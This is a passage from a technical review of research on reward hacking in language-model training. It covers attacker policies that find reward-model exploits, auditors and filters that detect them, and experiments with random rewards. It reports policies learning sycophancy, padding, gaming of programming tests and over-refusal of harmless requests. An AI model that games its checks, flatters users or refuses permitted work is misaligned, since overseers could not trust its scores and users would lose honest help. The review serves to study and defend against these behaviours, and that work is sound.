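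They combined four kinds of training. Three penalize the reward model when a change to an answer raises its score. The first makes small, simple edits, such as swapping letters or repeating words. The second makes small word replacements chosen with the help of the model's gradients, and the third inserts an unrelated sentence. The fourth, projected gradient descent, slightly shifts the numerical representation of the text in the direction that most harms the model's predictions, and trains the model to predict well anyway.

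In the test of the combination on a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the search could make up to 512 successive edits to an answer, with 256 candidates at each step.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Replacements suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
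| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The third row shows results for an attack that was not in the training. The attacker needed more edits but still nearly always succeeded. In the search models too, training against either word changes or inserted sentences did not reliably protect against the other. Reward models were a partial exception, since training against inserted sentences also made them harder to attack with word changes.

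This approach depends on knowing in advance which edits are worthless. Typos and stray sentences are easy cases because nobody wants them, but an extra paragraph of explanation is harder to judge, and Tamber and colleagues do not train against it. Their method corrects a list of known weaknesses, although the list covers kinds of edits rather than features of good and bad answers.

Even so, the corrected models helped in policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against the original and corrected reward models at two strengths of KL penalty. Policies trained on corrected models diverged less from the reference policy. Lower divergence alone doesn't show less reward hacking, since any reward model with weaker preferences would move a policy less, whether the lost preferences were spurious or genuine. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash judged the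 policies' quality on 1,774 prompts. With the stronger KL penalty, it preferred the policy from a moderately corrected reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy from the original in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

A more heavily corrected reward model fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than the original. Policies trained on it still beat those trained on the original, and did about as well as those trained on the moderately corrected model. As with Adv-RM, accuracy on ordinary comparisons poorly predicted how well a reward model held up under optimization.

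## Sorting an attacker's outputs into exploits and improvements

A policy that learns to get a higher score may have found an error in the reward model or become better at the task. An attacker policy's high-scoring answers are ambiguous in the same way, because some of them deserve their scores. Developers need to label each one as an exploit or an improvement before using it to correct the reward model.

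Treating an exploit as an improvement leaves the error in the reward model, while the opposite mistake trains it to score good answers lower. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to label outputs as exploits or improvements, so it cannot detect an error that both models share. Other methods base the labels on human-written answers, the reward model itself, which policy wrote the answers, or a collection of known exploits.

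### Counting every policy answer as worse than a human one

The simplest rule is to label human-written answers as good and everything the policy writes as bad. Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) applies the same idea to agents that learn from demonstrations. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN, 2024) does something similar with language models. In each round, the previous round's model answers a set of prompts, and the new model learns to prefer the human answers to its predecessor's.

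For a given prompt, let $p_H(y)$ be the probability that a person writes answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. If a classifier sees equal numbers of human and policy answers, the best it can do is to give $y$ a probability of being human of

$$D(y) = \frac{p_H(y)}{p_H(y) + \pi(y)}$$

The log-odds are $\log\frac{p_H(y)}{\pi(y)}$. If the policy receives these log-odds as its reward, its average reward is

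$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{p_H(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_H)$$

which is zero when the policy writes exactly what people write, in the same proportions, and negative otherwise. The two published methods use somewhat different objectives, but they have the same fixed point. There, the classifier gives every answer a probability of one half, and the labels no longer push the policy anywhere.

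As long as the policy is worse than the people it imitates, the labels are mostly right. Suppose people solve one kind of mathematics problem 60% of the time, and the classifier's only input is whether an answer is correct.

| Policy's accuracy | Classifier's probability that a correct answer is human | Probability that a wrong answer is human |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
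| 90% | 40% | 80% |

When the policy solves 30% of the problems, the classifier scores correct answers higher, so training helps. When it solves 90%, a wrong answer is stronger evidence of a human writer than a correct one, so the classifier scores mistakes higher and training pushes the policy back towards 60%.

A policy can pass this point much earlier for one feature than for another. Language models make fewer spelling mistakes than most people, so a classifier could reward typos while still correctly rewarding accurate facts. This labelling rule is a version of Claim A that uses people's answers instead of the reference policy's. It penalizes any feature that the policy shows more often than people do, whether that feature is padding or skill.

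### Training on the reward model's own ranking

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which keeps updating the reward model during policy training without new labels. The policy writes several answers to each prompt. R2M marks the highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring as worse, and trains the reward model on that pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term spreads out the scores for each prompt, because late in training the answers become so similar that the reward model scores them almost equally.

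If the reward model overrates padding, the padded answer gets the "better" label, and the update can widen its lead. The paper argues that the second term creates no false distinctions, because it has no effect when all the answers score the same and because random errors cancel on average. This argument doesn't cover a consistent bias towards one feature, which produces neither tied scores nor random errors.

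R2M adds a small module that feeds the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing an answer, into the reward model. This new information means the revised scores can differ from the original ones. The paper also proves a tighter limit on the reward model's error if the combined representation points at least partly towards an ideal one. The truly preferred answer defines that ideal, so training cannot check whether the condition holds.

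To limit how much its self-made labels can change the reward model, R2M freezes the language model inside it, so the labels can alter only the added module and the final scoring layer. R2M also always gives the original representation some weight. The researchers tested the updated reward model on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4's ratings, not R2M's own scores. Accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another.

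Such accuracy poorly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimization, so the policies are a better test. On a benchmark that adjusts a model judge's verdicts for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 28.4% of comparisons after training on the frozen reward model and 34.5% after training with R2M. The R2M-trained policy's answers were also about 8% shorter, so it did not win by inflating length. Updating only the scoring layer, without the policy's hidden states, gave a win rate of 31.0%.

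### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (ARA) trains an attacker policy, which the paper calls the hacker, and a classifier called the *auditor* against a frozen reward model. The auditor takes the reward model's *activations*, the numbers it computes just before its final score, and estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that an answer is genuine. The reward model compresses these activations into one score, so the auditor can still assign different probabilities to two answers with equal scores.

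The attacker trains on

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

with a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The paper sets $\lambda_A$ to 0.5, so an answer loses about 0.05 points if the auditor is 90% sure that it is genuine and 1.15 points if the auditor is 10% sure. Unlike Adv-RM's attacker, this one therefore stays close to ordinary language.

The auditor learns from examples of both exploits and genuine answers. The genuine examples are the preferred answers in the original dataset, which the researchers checked against ground-truth measures for each task "to reduce circularity". Without that check, the auditor would learn what counts as genuine from the same comparisons that the reward model learned its errors from.

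Its examples of exploits come from the attacker, after a filter. For each prompt the dataset has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_\ell$, and the attacker adds its own answer $y_a$. Write $h_w$, $h_\ell$ and $h_a$ for the reward model's activations on the three. The filter combines two quantities:

$$C = \frac{(h_w - h_\ell)^\top (h_a - h_\ell)}{\|h_w - h_\ell\|\,\|h_a - h_\ell\|}, \qquad G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{R(y_a) - R(y_w)}{|R(y_w) - R(y_\ell)|}\right)$$

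(The paper adds a small constant to the denominators to prevent division by zero.) $C$ compares two directions: the one that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and the one that leads from the rejected answer to the attacker's. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. $G$ measures how far the attacker's answer outscores the preferred one, in units of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The filter score is

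$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the attacker's answer 4, so $G = 2$. If the attacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same way as the preferred answer does, with $C = 0.9$, then $S = 0.2$. If it differs in a different way, with $C = 0.1$, then $S = 1.8$, and the answer is a much stronger candidate for an exploit. If the attacker's answer scored only 1.5, $G$ would be 0 and the answer could not count as an exploit.

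The filter relies on improvements resembling the improvement in the dataset pair. Suppose the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one. Padding may then move the activations in the preferred direction, so $C$ is high and the filter does not label the padded answer an exploit. According to the paper, ARA can miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from flaws in the preference data. The filter may also label a real improvement an exploit. This could happen if the preferred answer was only more polite than the rejected one and the attacker's answer is the only correct one, because correctness would move the activations in a different direction from politeness.

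### How much the filter contributed

The researchers compared several ways of choosing the exploit examples. The table gives the AUC of each resulting auditor, which is the probability that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). The other columns show how often Llama-3.1-8B policies trained with each auditor gave in to a mistaken user, and how often they gamed the tests in programming tasks.

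| Exploit examples | AUC | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the attacker's answers | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by $C$ alone | 0.70 | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| Chosen by $G$ alone | 0.78 | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| Confirmed by ground-truth measures | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| Chosen by $S$ | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Labeling every one of the attacker's answers an exploit is close to the rule in imitation learning, and it worked fairly well, probably because most of the answers were exploits. In a separate comparison of attackers, the yield of verified exploits was 0.71, but it fell to 0.44 for an attacker whose reward already discounted suspicious answers, because ordinary good answers also earned that reward. Labeling every answer an exploit is risky for an ordinary policy, whose answers include far more improvements.

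$G$ alone accounted for most of the full filter's effect. It flags an answer as suspicious when the answer outscores the human-preferred one by a wide margin. That is sensible while the preferred answers are about as good as the policy can write, but a policy that surpasses them will have large values of $G$ for legitimate reasons. Filtering on $G$ then limits the policy to about the quality of the preferred answers, as imitation does.

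The filter did slightly better than examples confirmed by ground truth, but the difference was only 0.02 with three random seeds and may be noise. The auditor's genuine examples had already passed a ground-truth check, so this result does not show that the auditor can do without ground truth.

The researchers also tested whether the auditor had learned only to recognize the preference direction, which was used to choose its examples. On a set of genuine answers far from that direction and exploits close to it, a classifier based on the direction alone fell from an AUC of 0.64 to 0.43, worse than chance. The full auditor fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had learned more than the direction.

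### Discounting the reward

Instead of retraining the reward model, as Adv-RM does, ARA has the auditor discount suspicious scores during policy training:

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\; A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the discount is. The researchers used 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for programming. On a balanced set of 1,000 high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so its scores didn't help tell them apart. The auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%.

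Multiplying in this way makes sense only if rewards are positive, so a developer has to choose a scale on which they are. Otherwise, discounting an exploit's score from −2 to −0.1 would increase its reward.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained" is a reward model that learned from ARA's attacks in the ordinary way, without an auditor.

| | Reference policy | Plain reward training | Adv-RM | Retrained | ARA |
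|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Under ARA, sycophancy returned almost to its starting level while helpfulness stayed close to that of plain training. Code gaming remained nearly five times as common as in the reference policy. The ARA researchers attribute Adv-RM's shortfall to errors that its two reward models share through their training data, which fits the analysis in the previous section. They ran all the competing methods themselves and used GPT-4 to classify programs as gaming, so the gaps between methods are less certain than the gap between ARA and plain training.

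For the discount, the researchers report that the auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of answers, depending on the task and on whether the answers were genuine. Error rates that low would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the researchers report 0.79 to 0.84 for the same three tasks. The two sets of figures must come from different answers, and the AUC figures probably come from harder ones.

The auditor's accuracy also depends on which exploits it was trained on. Transfer between sycophancy and length exploits gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to and from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. Attacks generalized more readily than detection did. An attacker trained only to game programming tests raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

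The auditor stays frozen while the final policy trains. The paper argues that this is safe because the auditor has already faced an attacker that tried to evade it, and that an ordinary policy exerts less pressure. But the discounted reward is still a learned score, so a policy trained long enough could find answers that both the reward model and the auditor overrate.

### Choosing who writes the answer

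In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) set each answer's label before the answer is written. Their method, REFORM, looks for answers that clearly belong to one class, preferred or not preferred, but that the reward model scores as if they belonged to the other.

To meet the first condition, they choose which policy writes the answer. A policy trained on the preference data writes the good answers. For bad answers, they train another policy on the same data with every comparison reversed, so that the rejected answer counts as the better one.

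To meet the second condition, they use the reward model to steer the writing, one token at a time. Suppose the aim is a bad answer with a high score. At each step the method takes the $k$ most likely next tokens under the policy trained on reversed preferences, $\pi_{\text{rev}}$, and picks the token $t$ that maximizes

$$R(x, [y_{<i}, t]) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{rev}}(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. The first term favours tokens that raise the score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are a rough guide. For a good answer with a low score, the method uses the other policy and steers downwards.

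REFORM searches for both overrated bad answers and underrated good ones, while Adv-RM and ARA look only for overrated answers. REFORM can therefore find the good answers that a reward model underrates because it has learned to penalize a feature too heavily. Pathmanathan and Huang report that simpler methods, such as random changes to the text, found overrated bad answers but largely failed to find underrated good ones.

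They search for variants of the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, since earlier work suggests these pairs influence training most. They keep a bad answer only if it outscores the pair's preferred answer, and a good one only if it scores below the rejected answer. The reported dataset sizes imply two new pairs for every selected pair, the most the method can produce if it makes one variant of each kind. Either every search succeeded or the sizes include variants the filter should have removed.

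A label that comes from the writer is only as reliable as the writer. Suppose the policy trained on reversed preferences still writes a good answer one time in ten. Suppose also that steering fools the reward model on 40% of the bad answers, and that 90% of the good ones outscore the preferred answer because they deserve to. Then one in five of the answers that pass the filter carries the wrong label:

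$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

If the reward model improves until steering fools it on only 10% of the bad answers, half of the answers that pass are mislabelled. As the reward model gets better, labelling errors make up a growing share of its apparent mistakes, so repeating the procedure could eventually do more harm than good.

Pathmanathan and Huang asked Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 whether the generated answers belonged to their intended class, but did not remove the rejected answers before training. They suggest that developers with a larger budget could pay people to label the answers. They also mention that steering with the reward model could replace the separately trained policies. That would save computation, but the reward model would then supply both the label and the score that is supposed to disagree with it.

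The policies also inherit any biases in the preference data. If people chose the longer answer too often, the policy trained on their choices writes long answers, the reversed policy writes short ones, and REFORM treats length as part of what makes an answer good. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the method covers only errors that are not already built into the dataset. Their two datasets concern harmful requests, where good and bad answers are easier to tell apart than in a choice between two harmless essays.

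Pathmanathan and Huang tested the corrected reward models on answers that another language model had altered by padding them, capitalizing harmful words, or repeating or misspelling harmful phrases. The corrected models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though they did slightly worse on capitalization. In the version published in 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang put the average improvement at 35% to 45%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, drops of that size are within the margin of error.

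### Comparing suspects with known exploits

The methods described so far label whole answers. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to identify which features of an answer cause its undeserved score. They assume no access to the reward model and use only answers from the reference and trained policies.

The first step is to reconstruct the reward with a classifier like the one in imitation learning. Its input is one answer from the trained policy and four from the reference policy, and it learns to pick out the trained policy's. The best classifier gives an answer the score $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant for each prompt. If training reweighted answers as the earlier formula describes, this score equals the original reward divided by $\beta$, up to another constant. In tests on five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had a rank correlation of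 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones.

Even a perfect reconstruction would include the original reward's errors. To separate them, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the reconstructed model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The final score is a linear function of the activations, so it splits into one contribution per feature:

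$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active in the answer and $\omega_i$ is its fixed weight.

They then collect a set of known exploits and compute each feature's average contribution to their scores, $\bar{H}_i$. The obvious step would be to blame the features with the largest contributions. Beigi and colleagues warn against this, because the list would include features that matter in every answer, and they give helpfulness as an example. A padded answer to a medical question may be quite helpful, and much of its score may be deserved. They therefore compare each contribution with its normal level:

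$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's contribution across answers in general. They flag a feature if it raises the score of the known exploits and $H_i$ is above 2.

Suppose helpfulness contributes an average of 3.0 points to the exploits, compared with a normal average of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and restating the question contributes 0.8, compared with a normal 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Helpfulness contributes nearly four times as much, but its index is 0.2 because it is only 0.2 standard deviations above normal. Restatement's index is 3.5, so only restatement is flagged.

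The comparison also has weaknesses. If the policy already pads most of its answers and those answers set the normal level, padding is no longer unusual and its index falls. A genuine feature can also rise with the exploits. Long answers, both empty and useful, tend to occur on questions that ask for detail, and the index cannot separate the two unless the general sample contains enough good answers to similar questions.

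For a policy with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a policy that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19 features, including refusal phrases and hedging. The total contribution of the flagged features identified exploits with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three tests. In the length test, the flagged features reached 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length.

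Beigi and colleagues also retrained the policies with a reward that subtracts the flagged contributions. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the flagged features could be separated from the judgement of when to refuse. In an experiment with a known gold reward, the gold score rose from 3.52 to 4.38.

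Caveats and hedging are harder to judge, because honest answers sometimes need them. Lamparth and colleagues found that shortening answers made a policy overconfident, and a penalty on caveats might do the same. Beigi and colleagues' main measures of the corrected policies cover quality, length and refusals, but not whether the policies still express doubt when they should.

The set of known exploits can be small, about 100 to 500 answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that whoever collects it must already know what exploitation looks like in that domain, which limits the method's use against unanticipated exploits. The method can discover that restating the question is part of a length exploit, but only after someone has recognized that the answers are too long.

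## Cheap features that are genuine

A feature can rise easily because the policy is already good at something and training leads it to do that more often. In that case, contrary to Claims A and B, the easy rise is not a sign that the reward model is wrong to reward the feature, and suppressing the feature makes the answers worse. Some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics and image recognition, where people can check whether an answer is right.

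### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's math model. They replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse rewards, including one that gave each answer a point with 50% probability, whether or not it was correct. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, of which it had solved 49.4% before training.

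| What earned a point | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| An answer that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They also worked when the chance of receiving a point was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, though at different speeds.

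The reweighting formula predicts no change. A coin-toss reward is uncorrelated with every feature of the answers, so every policy gets the same average reward, and the best one under a KL penalty is the reference policy. If a feature drifts in this experiment, the training algorithm must be causing the drift.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO can update the policy several times on the same batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than 20% from where it started. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example with random rewards in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a permitted band from 0.4 to 0.6, and training pushes it back whenever it leaves the band. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Training can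 push that token back up into its band but never back down, so it tends to become even more likely.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of an answer and then writes what the program would print, although it has no way to run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Under Claim A, this habit is spurious because it became more common. It is also spurious under Claim B, because a policy that always wrote code would diverge from the reference policy by only 0.43 units.

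The model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) The model might have used code on easier problems, so the researchers also forced several models to begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing code (points) |
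|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

Code helped the two mathematics models and hurt the two general ones, even though the general models could produce it more easily, since they already wrote code in nearly every answer. But the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models do differ in how much more easily they produced code in correct answers than in wrong ones. The mathematics model wrote code in 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while the general model did so in 88% and 95%.

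Code reasoning can't explain the whole gain. If training had changed only how often the mathematics model wrote code, its accuracy would have risen to about 59%, which accounts for a little under half of the improvement. Training on wrong labels also improved accuracy on MATH-500 even when the researchers gave no reward to any answer containing Python.

### Did the model remember the answers?

Qwen2.5 was trained on a large amount of web text, which may have included MATH-500. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

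They then generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded as the problems got longer.

Some of the gain on MATH-500 may also have been possible without training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered its starting accuracy, and that training mostly restored the accuracy it had without the template. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

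In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model. As it trained on incorrect rewards, Qwen became more confident of the known answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, became worse at both. Altering activity in a few of Qwen's layers could strengthen or weaken the effect in Qwen. But the researchers treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, and training could also correct an answer by helping the model use a skill it already had. On the newer problems, where accuracy rose slightly, the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. The researchers attribute this improvement to better formatting and to abilities that training brought out.

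Memorization explains the gains in other experiments less well. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, though training became unstable and accuracy collapsed soon afterwards. Memorization could still explain this gain, since the base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination, but a weaker Qwen model with the same possible exposure did not gain as much.

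Chen and colleagues also dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs, turning clipping off often helped, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They argue instead that strong models lose less when rewards are random. If $n_c$ of the $G$ answers to a prompt are correct, the average loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it also gives 1.75 when 2 are correct, and its value always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given. The formula may explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why they improve.

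The best evidence against the view that memory alone explains such gains comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Using freshly generated school-style arithmetic problems, they trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. With random rewards, a checkpoint from shortly after the developers began adding curated, task-focused data gained an average of 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%, and four of its eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. A slightly earlier checkpoint gained 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones.

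In another test, both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The rewards were the same, so the difference came from what each version could already do. The researchers also replaced the problems with random tokens, leaving only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One version still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run, but it never got above 23% when they removed the instruction too.

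The gains from random rewards are unreliable. Across twelve later versions of OLMo, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, even though training does not. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this debate, concludes that the studies differ too much in their prompts, clipping and models to settle it.

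If the habit that grew was a working skill, Claims A and B would have wrongly cast suspicion on it. If it was recall of memorized answers, the suspicion was justified and MATH-500 was a poor gold reference. Both probably grew in Qwen. Even the evidence that forcing code helped comes from MATH-500. But Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall of the answers would not explain. In the 2026 version of their paper, they warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect genuine improvements in capability. A model that uses a skill more often still gives better answers, even if it has learned nothing new.

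### Extra length can be content or padding

Length is harder to judge than code, because a word count includes both useful detail and filler. Singhal and colleagues (2023) did not determine how much of the length added by training was useful.

Later work shows some conditions under which more text helps. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a reasoning model keep working by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. Its accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The improvement eventually levelled off, and adding "Wait" too many times could trap the model in a loop. The extra text was further reasoning, which gave the model a chance to catch its mistakes, so the result is not evidence that longer explanations are better in general.

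For answers that people read for information, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, propose a score that stops rewarding extra facts after a certain number, $K$. If an answer contains $S$ supported facts and $N$ unsupported ones, the score is the harmonic mean of

$$\frac{S}{S+N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

Suppose a reader wants about 20 facts, so $K = 20$. Going from 10 supported facts to 20 doubles the second quantity, but going from 20 to 40 leaves it unchanged. Length helps here only if the additional facts are true and the reader still wants more. Someone has to choose $K$, and the right value is different for a request for a date than for a biography.

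Lamparth and colleagues say that several mechanisms act through length. They note that auditing length as a whole is not enough to separate its useful part from its useless part, and that doing so requires something more, such as an intervention or gold labels.

A small extension of the Gaussian example shows why the same reward for length can help with one policy and harm with another. Suppose length is the sum of content and padding, which vary independently among the reference policy's answers. Content has a variance of 1 and padding a variance of $v$. Readers value each unit of content at 1 and each unit of padding at −0.3. If the reward model pays $w$ for each unit of length, training raises content by $w/\beta$ and padding by $wv/\beta$, so true quality changes by

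$$\frac{w}{\beta}\,(1 - 0.3\,v)$$

When padding varies as much as content, rewarding length raises quality by 0.7 for each unit of $w/\beta$. When padding has a variance of 4, quality falls by 0.2 per unit. The readers and the reward model are the same in both cases, but the second policy can pad more easily.

### Useful clues that an attacker can change

Image classifiers are one place to study what a system loses when it ignores everything that is easy to manipulate. An attacker can often make a classifier misidentify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference.

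*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains part of the problem with a toy example. Each input has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Let $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average makes far fewer mistakes than one that relies on $x_1$.

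Now suppose an attacker who knows the label can move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Moving each weak feature against the label reduces the average's accuracy to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{1/\sqrt{d}}\right) = \Phi(3 - 100\,\varepsilon)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Small changes never reverse the sign of $x_1$, so its accuracy stays at 95%.

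| Attacker's limit, $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At 0.06, the weak features of a $+1$ input look exactly like those of a $-1$ input. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no choice of classifier avoids the conflict. If a classifier is wrong on a share $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy against this attacker is at most

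$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the probability that $x_1$ matches the label. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. To exceed 95% on ordinary inputs, it has to trust the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can create that contradiction at will.

Under Claim B, we would discard all the weak features because they are easy to change. That is the right decision only against an attacker who can move them by more than about 0.0135, a little under half of $\eta$.

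Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such clues in real images. They define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

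A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. To test whether real classifiers rely on these features, the researchers took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each image slightly until a classifier put it in a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, most of the resulting pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked as a cat. A new classifier trained only on these pictures was 63.3% accurate on normal, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers always used the next class instead of a random one, so the visible content consistently matched the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

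The new classifiers must have learned something in the tiny alterations that helps identify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mostly kept the robust features. A classifier trained on it was about 85% accurate on normal photographs, compared with about 95% for one trained on the original images.

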